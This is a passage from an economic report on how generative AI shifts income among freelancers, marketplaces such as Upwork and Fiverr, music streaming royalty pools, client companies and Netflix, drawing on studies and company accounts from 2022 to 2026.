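Able freelancers may also be losing ground because they can no longer show clients their ability. On most marketplaces, a freelancer sends a short written proposal with each bid. If tailoring it to the job takes able people less effort, a tailored proposal signals ability, but ChatGPT can now tailor one for anyone.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, another large marketplace. They studied 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade a large sample of the proposals on questions such as whether the applicant had understood the task. If a proposal nearly copied others by the same freelancer, they removed its marks for tailoring. They used click records to measure how long each applicant spent on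 a proposal.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better than average improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting her bid by about $26, on jobs that typically paid about $113. By 2024 the same advantage was worth only about $15. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on their proposals also wrote better ones and were more likely to do the job well if hired. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longest were the least tailored.

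Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, estimated it on data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if clients could learn nothing about ability from proposals. Clients would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they can't easily win on price. Ratings and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

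In the simulation, average pay falls by 5 percent and freelancers' surplus falls by 4 percent. Clients' surplus rises by less than 1 percent, because the benefit of lower prices only slightly exceeds the loss from worse work. Most of the effect is therefore a transfer among freelancers.

The simulation is more extreme than the actual market was by 2024, when clients still paid something for a good proposal. It also leaves out any improvement in the work itself, which might help weaker freelancers even more. Writers could lose more than coders in this way, because a writer's proposal is also a sample of her work, but Galdin and Silbert didn't study writers.

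Their data seem to contradict Siddiq and Zhang, who found that reputation counted for less in exposed fields. The value that clients put on a better reputation score rose from about $28 to $46, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also found that employers on Freelancer.com relied more on past work on the site as cover letters became less informative. But Siddiq and Zhang give most software development an exposure score close to zero, so coders are mainly in their comparison group. Both findings could be right if clients rely more on reputation when they hire a programmer and less when they hire a translator. This is plausible because ChatGPT usually lets a weak translator deliver something readable, but a weak programmer who uses it can still deliver a program that fails.

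Reputation is also slow to reflect new skills. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues found in *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) that freelancers who use AI to learn new skills lack credible ways to prove them to clients.

### Why AI work can pay well while top freelancers lose

AI-related postings on Upwork have much higher budgets than other postings, which seems to conflict with the losses among the best freelancers. One explanation is that different freelancers win the AI-related work. The studies above identify strong freelancers by their ratings, past jobs or profiles, all of which reflect success in the old work. Ten years of good reviews for copywriting don't help a freelancer win jobs building chatbots and machine-learning models, which Chin and colleagues report were the largest type of task in AI-related postings in 2025, at 17.8 percent.

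Clients also request unusual combinations of skills more often in AI-related postings. Chin and colleagues found that pairs of tasks clients seldom requested together before generative AI made up 8.4 percent of the task pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4 percent in others. A client might want one freelancer to generate a video, edit it and add motion graphics. A freelancer who is competent at all three may now be worth more than an excellent specialist in one.

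The two findings can also both be true because budgets are measured per contract, not per freelancer. Suppose ten freelancers each used to get one 20-hour job a month. Clients now do the simple work themselves and post five 28-hour jobs at the same hourly rate. The average contract is 40 percent larger, but total hours fall from 200 to 140 and five freelancers have no work. Chin and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, since hours account for nearly all of the extra pay on hourly contracts. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same freelancers over time and record who wins the larger contracts.

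Some experienced freelancers keep their clients but get worse work from them. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients increasingly generate a draft and hire a freelancer to correct it, for less than they once paid for original work. Catching mistakes in fluent text takes skill, but clients treat it as something anyone could do. Writers also lose the practice that made them good. Rajpal's evidence is an unfinished interview study, but his argument matches what translators say about post-editing.

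### Changing fields and starting out

Freelancers can limit their losses by moving to a field where demand is holding up. Liu and colleagues found that exposed freelancers lost 11.6 percent of their earnings on average, while those who kept relying on exposed work lost 20.8 percent. The difference probably overstates the benefit of moving, because the people who moved may have been more adaptable to begin with.

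In *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) studied which freelancers changed fields after ChatGPT's release. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, their data cover 312,143 freelancers on a global platform, and those already active before the release sent 51 to 62 percent fewer bids afterward. Total contracts and earnings on the platform stayed steady. In fields such as copywriting and translation, where demand fell, freelancers moved into other kinds of work. In software and data analysis, the main change was an influx of new competitors, many from abroad, and established freelancers bid on fewer jobs worth over $1,000.

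The published version of the study, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, instead reports that exposed freelancers turned toward higher-value contracts. The earlier version separates the effects of falling demand from those of new competition, while the published one compares freelancers by exposure. A translator might seek larger contracts while a programmer facing new rivals settles for smaller ones. Freelancers earn nothing from a bid on a large contract unless the client accepts it.

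Both versions find that highly skilled freelancers were less likely to reposition. A legal translator who becomes a web designer gives up years of specialized learning, so she has more reason to stay. In the earlier formulas, her supply is less elastic, so she bears more of the fall in demand. Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators were more likely to leave their platform, which seems to conflict with this, but a translator with private clients can leave a platform and keep translating.

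Newcomers face more competition. On Freelancer.com, the share of applicants who had never been hired rose from 71 percent before ChatGPT to 84 percent after it. The average coding job drew 63 applications instead of 29, and each application's chance of winning fell by more than half. If clients also put more weight on reputation, beginners have a harder time getting the first job they need to start building one.

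Siddiq and Zhang found that cheaper and less credentialed freelancers gained relative to others, but this finding doesn't cover beginners, because everyone in their sample already had work in 2022. Income surveys can miss beginners too, since someone who never gets a first job has no freelance income to lose.

### Freelancers in Bangladesh and Kenya

Many freelancers in poorer countries sell simple work at low prices to clients in richer ones. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work. Sixteen, including thirteen of those users, said it was replacing freelancers. Eleven of the sixteen thought it mainly threatened others, such as beginners or people in other fields.

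Hasan calls their situation an adoption bind. Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but the price of the work falls when competitors and clients have the same tools. One designer said his community had an unwritten rule against making a logo for less than $5, but people now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. He had switched to academic writing, which is far more exposed to language models than design.

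Another freelancer said that when she asks clients why they offer less, they reply, "I can do this with AI, too." But only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most of the 30 were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups, so the interviews show how the bind could work but not how common it is.

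For *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi in 2024 and interviewed 20 of them. He had also scored four occupations on how far AI threatened their livelihoods. Writing scored as the least vulnerable, but the writers were the most worried, averaging 2.44 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.28 for transcribers. Writing scored as fairly safe partly because about a third of a freelance writer's work is unpaid, such as looking for jobs and sending proposals, and AI speeds up this work.

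Galdin and Silbert's data suggest that freelancers may not keep the time they save on each application. The average application took about 1.5 minutes before ChatGPT and 1.1 minutes in 2024, but each job drew more than twice as many applications. Applicants for one job therefore spent roughly 68 minutes applying in total, up from 43.

Latif also asked how confident freelancers were of finding enough work over the next six months. Those who felt in control of their work and were satisfied with their finances were more confident, while years of experience made no clear difference. The survey covered only active freelancers, so it excluded people AI had already driven out of freelancing.

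### Incomes across countries

A shift toward cheaper freelancers could move income from rich countries to poor ones. Suppose a client moves a ten-hour job from a copywriter in New York who charges $40 an hour to one in Dhaka who charges $10. The New York copywriter loses $400, the Dhaka copywriter gains $100 and the client saves $300. The $100 may matter more in Dhaka than the $400 did in New York, although freelancers as a group earn much less.

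The estimates from Upwork suggest a less favorable outcome, because cheaper freelancers lost contracts as well. If each copywriter had 100 such jobs a year and the changes in the table above applied to them, the New Yorker's income would fall from $40,000 to $34,800 and the other's from $10,000 to $9,400, narrowing the gap between them. Siddiq and Zhang don't report results by country, and rates also differ within countries, so the cheaper half of their sample can't be treated as the half that lives in poor countries.

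Losses that fall on poorer countries are large relative to local incomes. Liu and colleagues report that 92 percent of the freelancers on the platform they studied came from developing economies, where average income per person was about $6,800. Those with earnings averaged $493 a month, or about $5,900 a year, so a 20.8 percent loss is about $1,230 a year.

Latif notes that freelancers in developing countries have long won work from abroad by charging less. That advantage still helps them compete with a copywriter in New York, but it helps little against a tool that produces a logo for almost nothing.

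## Platforms: fees, billings and royalty pools

A freelance marketplace keeps a share of each client payment, called the take rate. Its revenue is the take rate multiplied by its billings, the total that clients pay. When clients switch to AI and billings fall, the marketplace can recover some of the lost revenue by raising the take rate, which adds to freelancers' losses.

### Raising the fee when billings fall

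Suppose a marketplace has billings of $1 million and a take rate of 20 percent. Billings fall by 10 percent, and the marketplace raises its take rate to 22 percent.

| | Before | Billings fall | Billings fall and take rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billings | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Platform receives | $200,000 | $180,000 | $198,000 |
| Freelancers receive | $800,000 | $720,000 | $702,000 |

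The higher fee moves $18,000 from freelancers to the platform. The platform's loss shrinks from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the freelancers' loss grows from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

Freelancers may recover part of the fee by charging more, as sellers pass on part of a tax. On a $100 job, the freelancer now keeps $78 instead of $80, a cut of 2.5 percent. With the earlier supply elasticity of 0.5 and demand elasticity of 1.5, prices rise by about 0.6 percent, so clients bear a quarter of the fee increase and freelancers three-quarters. If the supply elasticity is 2, clients bear 57 percent. Freelancers who can't easily leave the site therefore bear more of both the fall in demand and the fee increase that follows.

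Raising a platform's fee from 20 to 22 percent increases its revenue unless the rise drives away more than 9.1 percent of billings (1 − 20/22). In the short run, a platform can easily stay below that limit. Doubling a 10 percent fee would increase revenue unless the platform lost at least half its billings, and the 10 percent charge that Stanton and Thomas simulated cut hires by only about a quarter. The danger is that clients post fewer jobs later, or that freelancers and their regular clients start dealing with each other directly.

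### Upwork's accounts

Upwork's share of clients' spending has grown since 2022. That year clients spent about $4.1 billion on the site and Upwork's revenue was $618 million, or 15 percent. In its second-quarter results, Upwork (2026) reported that clients spent $1.95 billion in the first half of 2026 and that its revenue was $387 million, or almost 20 percent. At an annual rate, clients spent about 5 percent less than in 2022 and Upwork's revenue was about 25 percent higher, which left about 10 percent less for freelancers, before adjusting for inflation.

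Much of this increase came before billings fell, so it was probably not a response to AI. In May 2023 Upwork adopted a flat 10 percent fee for freelancers. The old fee fell from 20 to 5 percent as a freelancer earned more from the same client, so the change helped newcomers and cost freelancers with large, long-standing clients. In 2025 Upwork introduced a fee that varies by job from 0 to 15 percent. StockStory (2025), a stock-analysis service, calculated that revenue per client grew an average of 9.4 percent a year over the two years to September 2025, while billings were flat.

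Billings have since dropped, to $914 million in the third quarter (Upwork, 2026) from $1.02 billion a year earlier (Quartr, *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary*). The revenue and profit margins in the table come from StockStory's *Upwork's (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026), and the other rows are calculated from these figures.

| Upwork, July to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
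|---|---|---|---|
| Billings | $1,020m | $914m | −10% |
| Upwork's revenue | $201.7m | $185.6m | −8% |
| Revenue as a share of billings | 19.8% | 20.3% | +0.5 points |
| Left after Upwork's revenue | $818m | $728m | −11% |
| Operating profit | $30m | $35m | +16% |

Billings fell by the same percentage as in the hypothetical example, but Upwork's share of them rose by much less. If the share had stayed at 19.8 percent, Upwork would have received about $5 million less in the quarter. Freelancers lost about $90 million, nearly all of it because billings fell.

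The higher share doesn't necessarily mean that freelancers paid higher fees. Some of Upwork's revenue comes from a business that supplies contract workers to large companies, and clients pay some of its fees. Business Plus, a plan for small and medium-sized companies, grew by 132 percent in a year and now accounts for 8 percent of billings. Quartr credits Business Plus and the variable fee for an earlier rise in the take rate on Upwork's marketplace, from 18.3 to 18.9 percent. If clients on an expensive plan account for more of the billings, the average take rate can rise without any freelancer paying more.

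Upwork's owners did not bear the loss of revenue, at least in this quarter. Operating profit rose because costs fell by about $21 million, while revenue fell by $16 million. Some costs, such as payment processing, fall automatically when clients spend less. Others are people's pay, and Upwork had announced in October 2024 that it would cut about a fifth of its staff.

In the previous quarter, Upwork's net income fell by 22 percent to $25.4 million, while its adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation, pay in shares and one-off items, rose by 12 percent. Part of the difference came from about $13 million of one-off and similar charges, up from about $2.5 million a year earlier. The company still spent $110 million buying back its own shares in the first half of 2026, nearly twice its net income for the period.

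Upwork (2025) counted 794,000 active clients in September 2025. The company's newer figures for spending per client imply about 717,000 a year later, a fall of 10 percent. Average spending per client rose 8 percent to $5,418 over the same period, but this may be because small clients left rather than because any client spent more.

Upwork's billings from freelancers with AI skills rose 55 percent to $112 million. That implies about $72 million a year earlier, so all other billings fell about 15 percent, from about $948 million to $802 million. But Upwork reported growth in "AI-related work" in the second quarter (22 percent) and in billings from "AI-skilled talent" in the third. A designer who adds AI tools to her profile could move ordinary design work into the "AI-skilled" category. If many did so, ordinary work shrank by less than 15 percent.

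Upwork expects the decline to continue. StockStory reports that the company forecast revenue of about $173 million for the last quarter of 2026, almost 13 percent less than a year earlier.

### Fiverr's accounts

Fiverr, whose marketplace began with small fixed-price jobs, has lost far more clients. Its active buyers fell from 4.3 million at the end of 2022 to 3.3 million in September 2025 (Benzinga, *Fiverr Sees Growth In Buyer Spend Fueled By AI Investments*, 2025) and 2.4 million in September 2026 (Edgeman, *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). Spending per buyer rose from $330 to $373 in the last year of that period. These changes imply that annual billings fell by about 16 percent that year, to roughly $0.9 billion.

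Fiverr's take rate rose from 27.6 to 28.2 percent, too little to offset the fall in billings. Applied to annual billings, these rates imply that marketplace revenue fell by about 14 percent and freelancers' receipts by about 17 percent. The latest quarter was worse, with marketplace revenue down 24.7 percent to $55.4 million. Fiverr already keeps more than a quarter of what clients pay, so it may have less room than Upwork to charge more.

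Fiverr has instead built up income that doesn't depend on freelance jobs. For 2025, it reported that marketplace revenue fell 1.8 percent to $297.5 million, while services revenue grew 50.9 percent to $133.4 million and net income rose from $18.2 million to $21.0 million. Services include AutoDS, which sells software to online shops. RWS similarly offset lost translation revenue with its data business for AI developers. By the third quarter of 2026, growth in Fiverr's services had slowed to 3.4 percent, too little to offset the marketplace's decline.

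Fiverr's owners and staff have both lost from the decline. In September 2025 the company announced it would cut about 250 jobs, roughly 30 percent of its workforce. A year later, total quarterly revenue was $17 million lower, at $90.9 million. Adjusted EBITDA fell from about $24 million, or 22.4 percent of revenue (Fiverr, 2025), to $14.5 million. On that measure, the owners absorbed more than half of the lost revenue, and lower costs covered the rest.

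Fiverr's explanation is that fewer clients find its site. People increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of using a search engine, so they click on fewer of the links that Fiverr depended on. Its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, called this "a funnel problem" and not a problem with freelancers' talent. Upwork also says that AI assistants are disrupting search.

This matters for who bears the cost because a client who never reaches Fiverr may still hire somebody. If a bakery owner who used to find logo designers through Google now asks friends for a name, Fiverr loses its fee but a local designer gets the job. Fiverr's accounts would look the same if the owner had an AI assistant make the logo, but then no designer would be hired. Fiverr has a reason to prefer the search explanation, since a company can fix its advertising more easily than it can persuade clients to want human work. But it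 also attributes part of the decline in buyers to a shrinking number of low-value jobs, and it said in February 2026 that it would put less effort into them, so some of the decline is its own choice.

Larger projects have held up better. Those worth $1,000 or more made up 16 percent of the value of completed projects, and in graphics and design they grew by a mid-teens percentage over the year. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that postings fell most in low-budget submarkets. These figures don't show how many designers share the larger projects, and neither company publishes separate accounts for writing, translation or illustration.

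Fiverr and Upwork now let clients hire from inside ChatGPT and Claude. Fiverr says that spending by first-time buyers who arrived through AI tools grew by 64 percent in a quarter, and Upwork says that spending on work started through its connection for AI agents grew by more than 150 percent in October 2026. Neither company gave a dollar amount. An increase of 150 percent could mean growth from $100,000 to $250,000, which would offset almost none of the $106 million fall in Upwork's quarterly billings.

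### Royalty pools in music streaming

A marketplace that loses billings loses revenue unless it raises its fee. A music-streaming service can keep all its revenue when AI tracks replace human ones, because its listeners pay a monthly subscription or hear advertisements regardless of how much they play or who made the music. The service puts a fixed share of its revenue into a royalty pool and divides the pool among tracks in proportion to their streams.

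If a royalty pool holds $1 million and covers 250 million streams, each stream earns 0.4 cents, and a musician with 2.5 million streams earns $10,000, or 1 percent of the pool. If AI tracks then draw 5 percent of all streams without bringing in new subscribers, their uploaders receive $50,000 and human musicians receive $950,000 instead of $1 million. The service still pays out $1 million and keeps the same share of its revenue.

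Human musicians lose this money even if nobody stops listening to them. Suppose listeners stream human music the same 250 million times and add about 13 million streams of AI music, perhaps as background while they sleep. AI then has 5 percent of the total, each stream earns 0.38 cents, and the musician with 2.5 million streams gets $9,500. A photographer whose work is in a stock library loses money only when a buyer chooses an AI picture over hers, but each AI stream in a royalty pool slightly reduces the payments to everyone else in it.

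If the AI tracks attracted enough subscribers to enlarge the pool by about 5.3 percent, human musicians would break even and the service would gain. The service would also gain if it supplied the AI tracks itself, because it would keep the $50,000. Royalties go to rights holders, often record companies, so a musician's loss also depends on her contract.

Deezer, a French streaming service that uses software to detect AI music, has published the most detailed figures. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and about 60,000 a day in January 2026, when they made up 39 percent of new uploads. In November 2025, Deezer said these tracks accounted for only about 0.5 percent of streams. It also judged that up to 85 percent of AI music streams in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that bots played the tracks to collect royalties.

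At those rates, AI tracks would take $5,000 from a $1 million pool if the service paid for every stream, and about $750 if it excluded the fraudulent 85 percent. The 5 percent example is ten times the share Deezer measured in 2025. Deezer's count leaves out tracks that its software misses and songs that musicians made partly with AI. The company also sells its detection tool, so it benefits if people consider the problem serious. Because uploads are growing rapidly, figures from early 2026 are a weak guide to the end of that year.

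Fraud can take large sums from a royalty pool before anyone detects it. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. They said he had collected more than $10 million in royalties. Since streaming services divide fixed pools, that money would have come mostly from other rights holders.

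Streaming services have changed their rules to limit such losses. Deezer leaves fully AI-generated tracks out of its automatic recommendations and excludes streams it judges fraudulent from royalty payments. Since 2024 Spotify, the largest service, has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. At 0.4 cents a stream, somebody who uploaded a million AI tracks and got 500 streams for each would lose all $2 million in royalties under this rule. The rule also costs a human musician $3.60 a year for a song with 900 streams.

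Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from musicians, went further in January 2026 and banned music made wholly or largely by AI. The site has no common royalty pool, so an AI track there would have hurt only the musicians whose sales it replaced.

### What the models predict

Economists have also built theoretical models of platforms that carry both human and AI content. The models' predictions depend on assumptions that nobody has yet checked against platforms' records.

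In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Content Creation, and Platforms*, Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas model a search engine that summarizes other people's web pages. As its summaries improve, fewer readers visit the pages, and the search engine captures a larger share of the creators' advertising revenue. This share, δ, works like a take rate, because creators keep only 1 − δ of what their content earns.

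Creators join the market until the next one would make no profit. If y is the value of users' attention, γ the share they spend on content, e a creator's cost of entry and σ how easily users swap one creator's content for another's, then without AI the number of creators n is:

n = γy / (e × σ)

With summaries, the same steps give:

n = γy × (1 − δ) / (e × σ)

If the search engine captures 20 percent of the revenue, the number of creators falls by 20 percent. The price of content, meaning the annoyance of advertisements, rises by 25 percent because creators need $1.25 of revenue to keep $1. Users would therefore see more advertisements and get less content. Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas conclude that consumers of content lose, though new services built on the platform may offset part of the loss.

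In this model, the search engine never drives out every creator, because it also earns money from software developers who use the creators' content. The model assumes that each additional creator adds less to the developers' output than the one before, so the last few creators are extremely valuable, and the search engine always leaves them enough revenue to stay. A platform without income from developers would have less reason to do so. Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas also warn that small changes to the model can reverse its effects.

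The stock-image study partly tests the model. Fewer artists worked without AI, as predicted, but the total number of artists rose because they could sell AI pictures, which creators in the model can't. The price prediction remains untested because the stock library kept its prices fixed.

In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model a market in which creators can use AI, which produces work cheaply but only up to a certain quality. In the model, the least skilled creators leave the market, those in the middle switch to AI, and only the most skilled keep working without it. Human work of middling quality disappears, because it costs far more than AI work and is only slightly better.

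Upwork's freelancers don't fully fit this pattern, since those with stronger profiles lost more contracts than those with weaker ones. However, a strong profile isn't the same as great skill.

Whether users gain depends on how much harder AI content makes it to find what they want. Suppose a picture is worth $10 to a buyer and costs $4, leaving $6 of surplus. If AI cuts the price to $2 but the buyer spends $3 worth of extra time sorting through near-identical pictures, the surplus drops to $5. In Zhang and Zhang's model, total welfare rises steadily with the volume of AI content when users hardly mind the clutter. When they mind it a lot, welfare rises and then falls, or simply falls. Measurements so far don't settle which case is closer to reality. Goldberg and Lam found that sales grew after AI images arrived, but that buyers did not end up with the better human-made pictures on offer.

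Zhang and Zhang also simulate the transition, using 50 human creators, 3 AI models and 1,000 consumers. Many creators drop out before the market partly recovers. But the researchers chose settings under which some human creators survive and others don't, so the simulation isn't evidence that some would survive.

*The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, predicts that AI will flood platforms with so much content that supply and demand can no longer balance. Its model assumes that AI supply is infinite at any price above its cost. In a normal market, competition would push the price down to that cost, and uploaders would supply only as much as people wanted. The prediction makes more sense for platforms where uploading is free and the price can't adjust, which is closer to Deezer's situation.

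Both papers consider ways for platforms or governments to limit the volume of AI content. Zhang tests changes to platform fees and recommendations, and Zhang and Zhang propose a tax on that volume. If a platform charged for AI uploads, human creators would gain from having less competition, but the platform would keep the fees unless it shared them with creators through the royalty pool.

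## Client firms and studios: who keeps the savings

Upwork's and Fiverr's accounts show that clients are spending less on freelancers, but not what they do with the money. Payment records from Ramp, a US company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, show some of what they do with it.

### What companies stopped buying

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Ryan Stevens, Ramp's director of applied science, followed companies that had paid a freelance marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022. He counted their payments to seven marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic. *What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026) reports Ramp's update to early 2026.

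| Share of the companies' spending | Late 2021 | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplaces | 0.66% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% | 5.98% |

At these rates, a company that spends $1 million a quarter would have cut its payments to marketplaces from $6,600 to $1,000 and increased its payments to the two AI companies from zero to almost $60,000.

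Stevens sorted the companies into four groups by how much they relied on marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, to estimate how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance spending. By the third quarter of 2025, marketplaces' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group than in the least reliant one, and AI's share had risen by 0.8 points more. He concludes that the most reliant companies spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each $1 they cut from marketplaces. For the second most reliant group he estimates $0.30, which is statistically significant only in the last quarter. On those figures, a company that stops paying a freelancer $1,000 spends $30 to $300 on AI and keeps $700 to $970.

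The 15-point and 0.8-point changes would give a ratio of about $0.05, but the way Stevens chose the companies is a bigger problem. Many companies that bought freelance work in early 2022 needed it only temporarily. A start-up that paid for a logo, a website and a batch of product descriptions that spring would be placed in the most reliant group, yet it would have bought less the next year with or without ChatGPT. The decline may also have started before ChatGPT's release, because the most reliant companies spent significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022. Stevens notes that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

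Moretti describes the shift to AI as accelerating. By early 2026, 58.5 percent of the companies had stopped buying freelance work altogether, about eight percentage points more than in the second quarter of 2025. But a constant rate of departure would produce the same figures. If 5.7 percent of the remaining buyers stop each quarter, about half have stopped after three years and 58.5 percent after three and three-quarter years. Ordinary turnover usually slows because the least committed buyers leave first, so the steady rate may reflect some growing effect of AI. A comparison with companies that bought freelance work in, say, early 2017 would help show how many stop without generative AI.

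As with the shares of Upwork postings, marketplaces' share of company spending can fall without freelancers losing any income, if companies spend more on other things. Stevens found that total spending on marketplaces began to shrink steadily only around the third quarter of 2024, so part of the earlier fall in the share came from growth in other spending.

Most of the AI spending can't have replaced freelancers, because AI's share rose by more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell up to the third quarter of 2025. Companies also use AI to write software, answer customers and add features to their own products. However, Stevens's records miss some of the cost of replacing a freelancer, including payments to Google, Microsoft, Meta and specialist image generators, and the time of employees who take over the work. Suppose a marketing manager who costs $50 an hour spends two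 hours producing a blog post that used to cost $200. If the AI costs $6, the company saves $94 rather than $194.

Some of the lost work was not creative. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* lists fixing code alongside writing blog posts and designing logos, and the seven marketplaces include Arc, for programmers, and Catalant, for business consultants. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that online marketplaces are a small part of the labor market and mostly leave out work done in teams, so the results may not apply to employees. Ramp's records are good evidence that companies have shifted spending away from marketplaces, but weaker evidence of how much of the shift AI caused or how much money it saved.

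### How a saving reaches customers

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. When a saving applies to every unit a firm sells, and many firms compete, it depends on elasticities in the same way as a tax:

Pass-through = eS / (eS + eD)

Here eS is the elasticity of supply of the firms' product and eD is the elasticity of their customers' demand. The soda taxes fit this formula if eS was 6, since 6 / (6 + 1.5) is 80 percent. Pass-through is high when firms can easily expand, because each one cuts its price to win customers from the others.

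The formula suits an agency that sells each piece of work once. Every new manual needs its own translation, so the translator's fee is a cost of every sale. The agency in the medical-pump example saved $550, so complete pass-through would have lowered its price from $2,000 to $1,450. The same is true of a design agency that makes a new logo for each client.

A client that receives a logo or a manual uses the same work for all its customers, so the work is a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many units the client sells.

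Suppose the greeting-card company pays $1 to print and ship each card. It sells 2,000 cards at $3 each, and would sell 100 more for each 10-cent price cut. Under the markup rule used earlier for freelancers' bids, the most profitable price is the cost of one more card times e/(e − 1), where e is now the elasticity of demand for the company's cards. At $3 that elasticity is 1.5, so the most profitable price is $1 × 3 = $3. The rule does not include the cost of the picture.

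| | Price | Cards sold | Sales minus printing | Picture | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human picture | $3.00 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $100 | $3,900 |
| AI picture | $3.00 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $5 | $3,995 |
| AI picture, lower price | $2.90 | 2,100 | $3,990 | $5 | $3,985 |
| Human picture, printing 20 cents cheaper | $2.90 | 2,100 | $4,410 | $100 | $4,310 |

The company keeps all $95 if it doesn't change the price, and a price cut would reduce its profit by $10. Cheaper printing, by contrast, lowers the most profitable price, and in this example customers get half of that saving. The picture can affect the price indirectly if customers like it less. In the earlier accounts, the AI picture was worth $20 less to the company. If that is because slightly fewer people want the card, the most profitable price falls by about half a cent.

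If a publisher saves $1,000 on the cover of a book that sells 5,000 copies, it saves 20 cents a copy. But cutting the price by 20 cents raises profit only if it would have done so without the saving. The same is true for a game maker that spends less on character art or a film studio that spends less on a script.

Customers benefit later, through new products. A card for retiring beekeepers that would bring in $60 after printing costs is worth making if the picture costs $5, but not if it costs $100. The beekeepers get a card that would not otherwise exist, and the illustrator loses nothing because nobody would have hired her to draw it. Buyers on the stock-image platform also gained, because they had more choice at the same price.

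New competitors can bring prices down too. If cheap pictures let more people start card companies, shoppers have more alternatives and e rises. If e rises from 1.5 to 2, the best price falls from $3 to $2, and the original company could lose far more than the $95 it saved. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, found that start-up activity in sectors highly exposed to AI was growing about 9 percentage points faster in 2025 than pre-pandemic trends implied. But the sectors it names are professional services, finance and information technology, and the pandemic may have changed the trend for reasons unrelated to AI.

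Direct evidence on prices is also thin. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses the national accounts to compare the quarter of US industries that used AI most with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, average price growth increased in both groups, from 1.2 to 2.3 percent a year in the AI-intensive industries and from 2.2 to 5.6 percent in the others. The increase was therefore about 2.3 percentage points smaller in the AI-intensive industries. The surge in energy and food prices in 2022 could explain much of that gap, and ChatGPT was available for only 13 of the 24 months. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference.

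They also found that labor's share of the value of output fell by about 1.1 percentage points a year in AI-intensive industries relative to other industries, while capital's share rose by 0.8. If AI caused these changes, owners and customers gained while workers received a smaller share of what their industries earned.

### Netflix's savings and prices

Netflix has been unusually open about using AI to save money. Its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that AI-enhanced footage for *The American Experiment* took half the usual time and cost half as much (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). Netflix also reported in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that productions had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles so far that year, mostly in post-production, the editing and effects work after filming.

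Netflix subscribers have not received a price cut. S&P Global (2026) attributes most of Netflix's 2025 revenue growth in the US and Canada to price increases early that year, and Netflix raised prices again in the US, Mexico and Spain in the first half of 2026. Members watched 2 percent more hours in that half-year than in the same period of 2025, while Netflix's revenue per hour watched, including advertising, rose from about 23 cents to about 26 cents. Netflix says that hours of viewing differ in value and that it is offering better and more varied programs.

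Sarandos said the savings "will likely be reinvested into more content", as the fixed-cost argument predicts. Gerut reports that Netflix's spending on content rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and could reach $20 billion in 2026, although the company's forecast of 10 percent growth would put it nearer $19 billion. Netflix's profit is growing faster than its content spending. The table uses the midpoint of Netflix's revenue forecast, and its 2025 figures are calculated from the company's quarterly results and profit margin.

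| Netflix | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $45.2bn | $51.2bn | +$6.0bn |
| Operating costs | $31.9bn | $35.1bn | +$3.2bn |
| Operating profit | $13.3bn | $16.1bn | +$2.8bn |

Netflix expects to keep 31.5 percent of its revenue as operating profit, up from 29.5 percent. AI is unlikely to explain much of the increase. Two percentage points of revenue is about $1 billion, so AI would have to save about $1.7 million per title even if productions used it on 600 titles by the end of the year. A streaming service's margin also rises whenever revenue grows faster than the cost of its programs, and Netflix said in its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* that it intended to raise the margin every year. It spent a record $4.7 billion buying back its shares in the second quarter of 2026, but it had just received a $2.8 billion fee for a failed merger.

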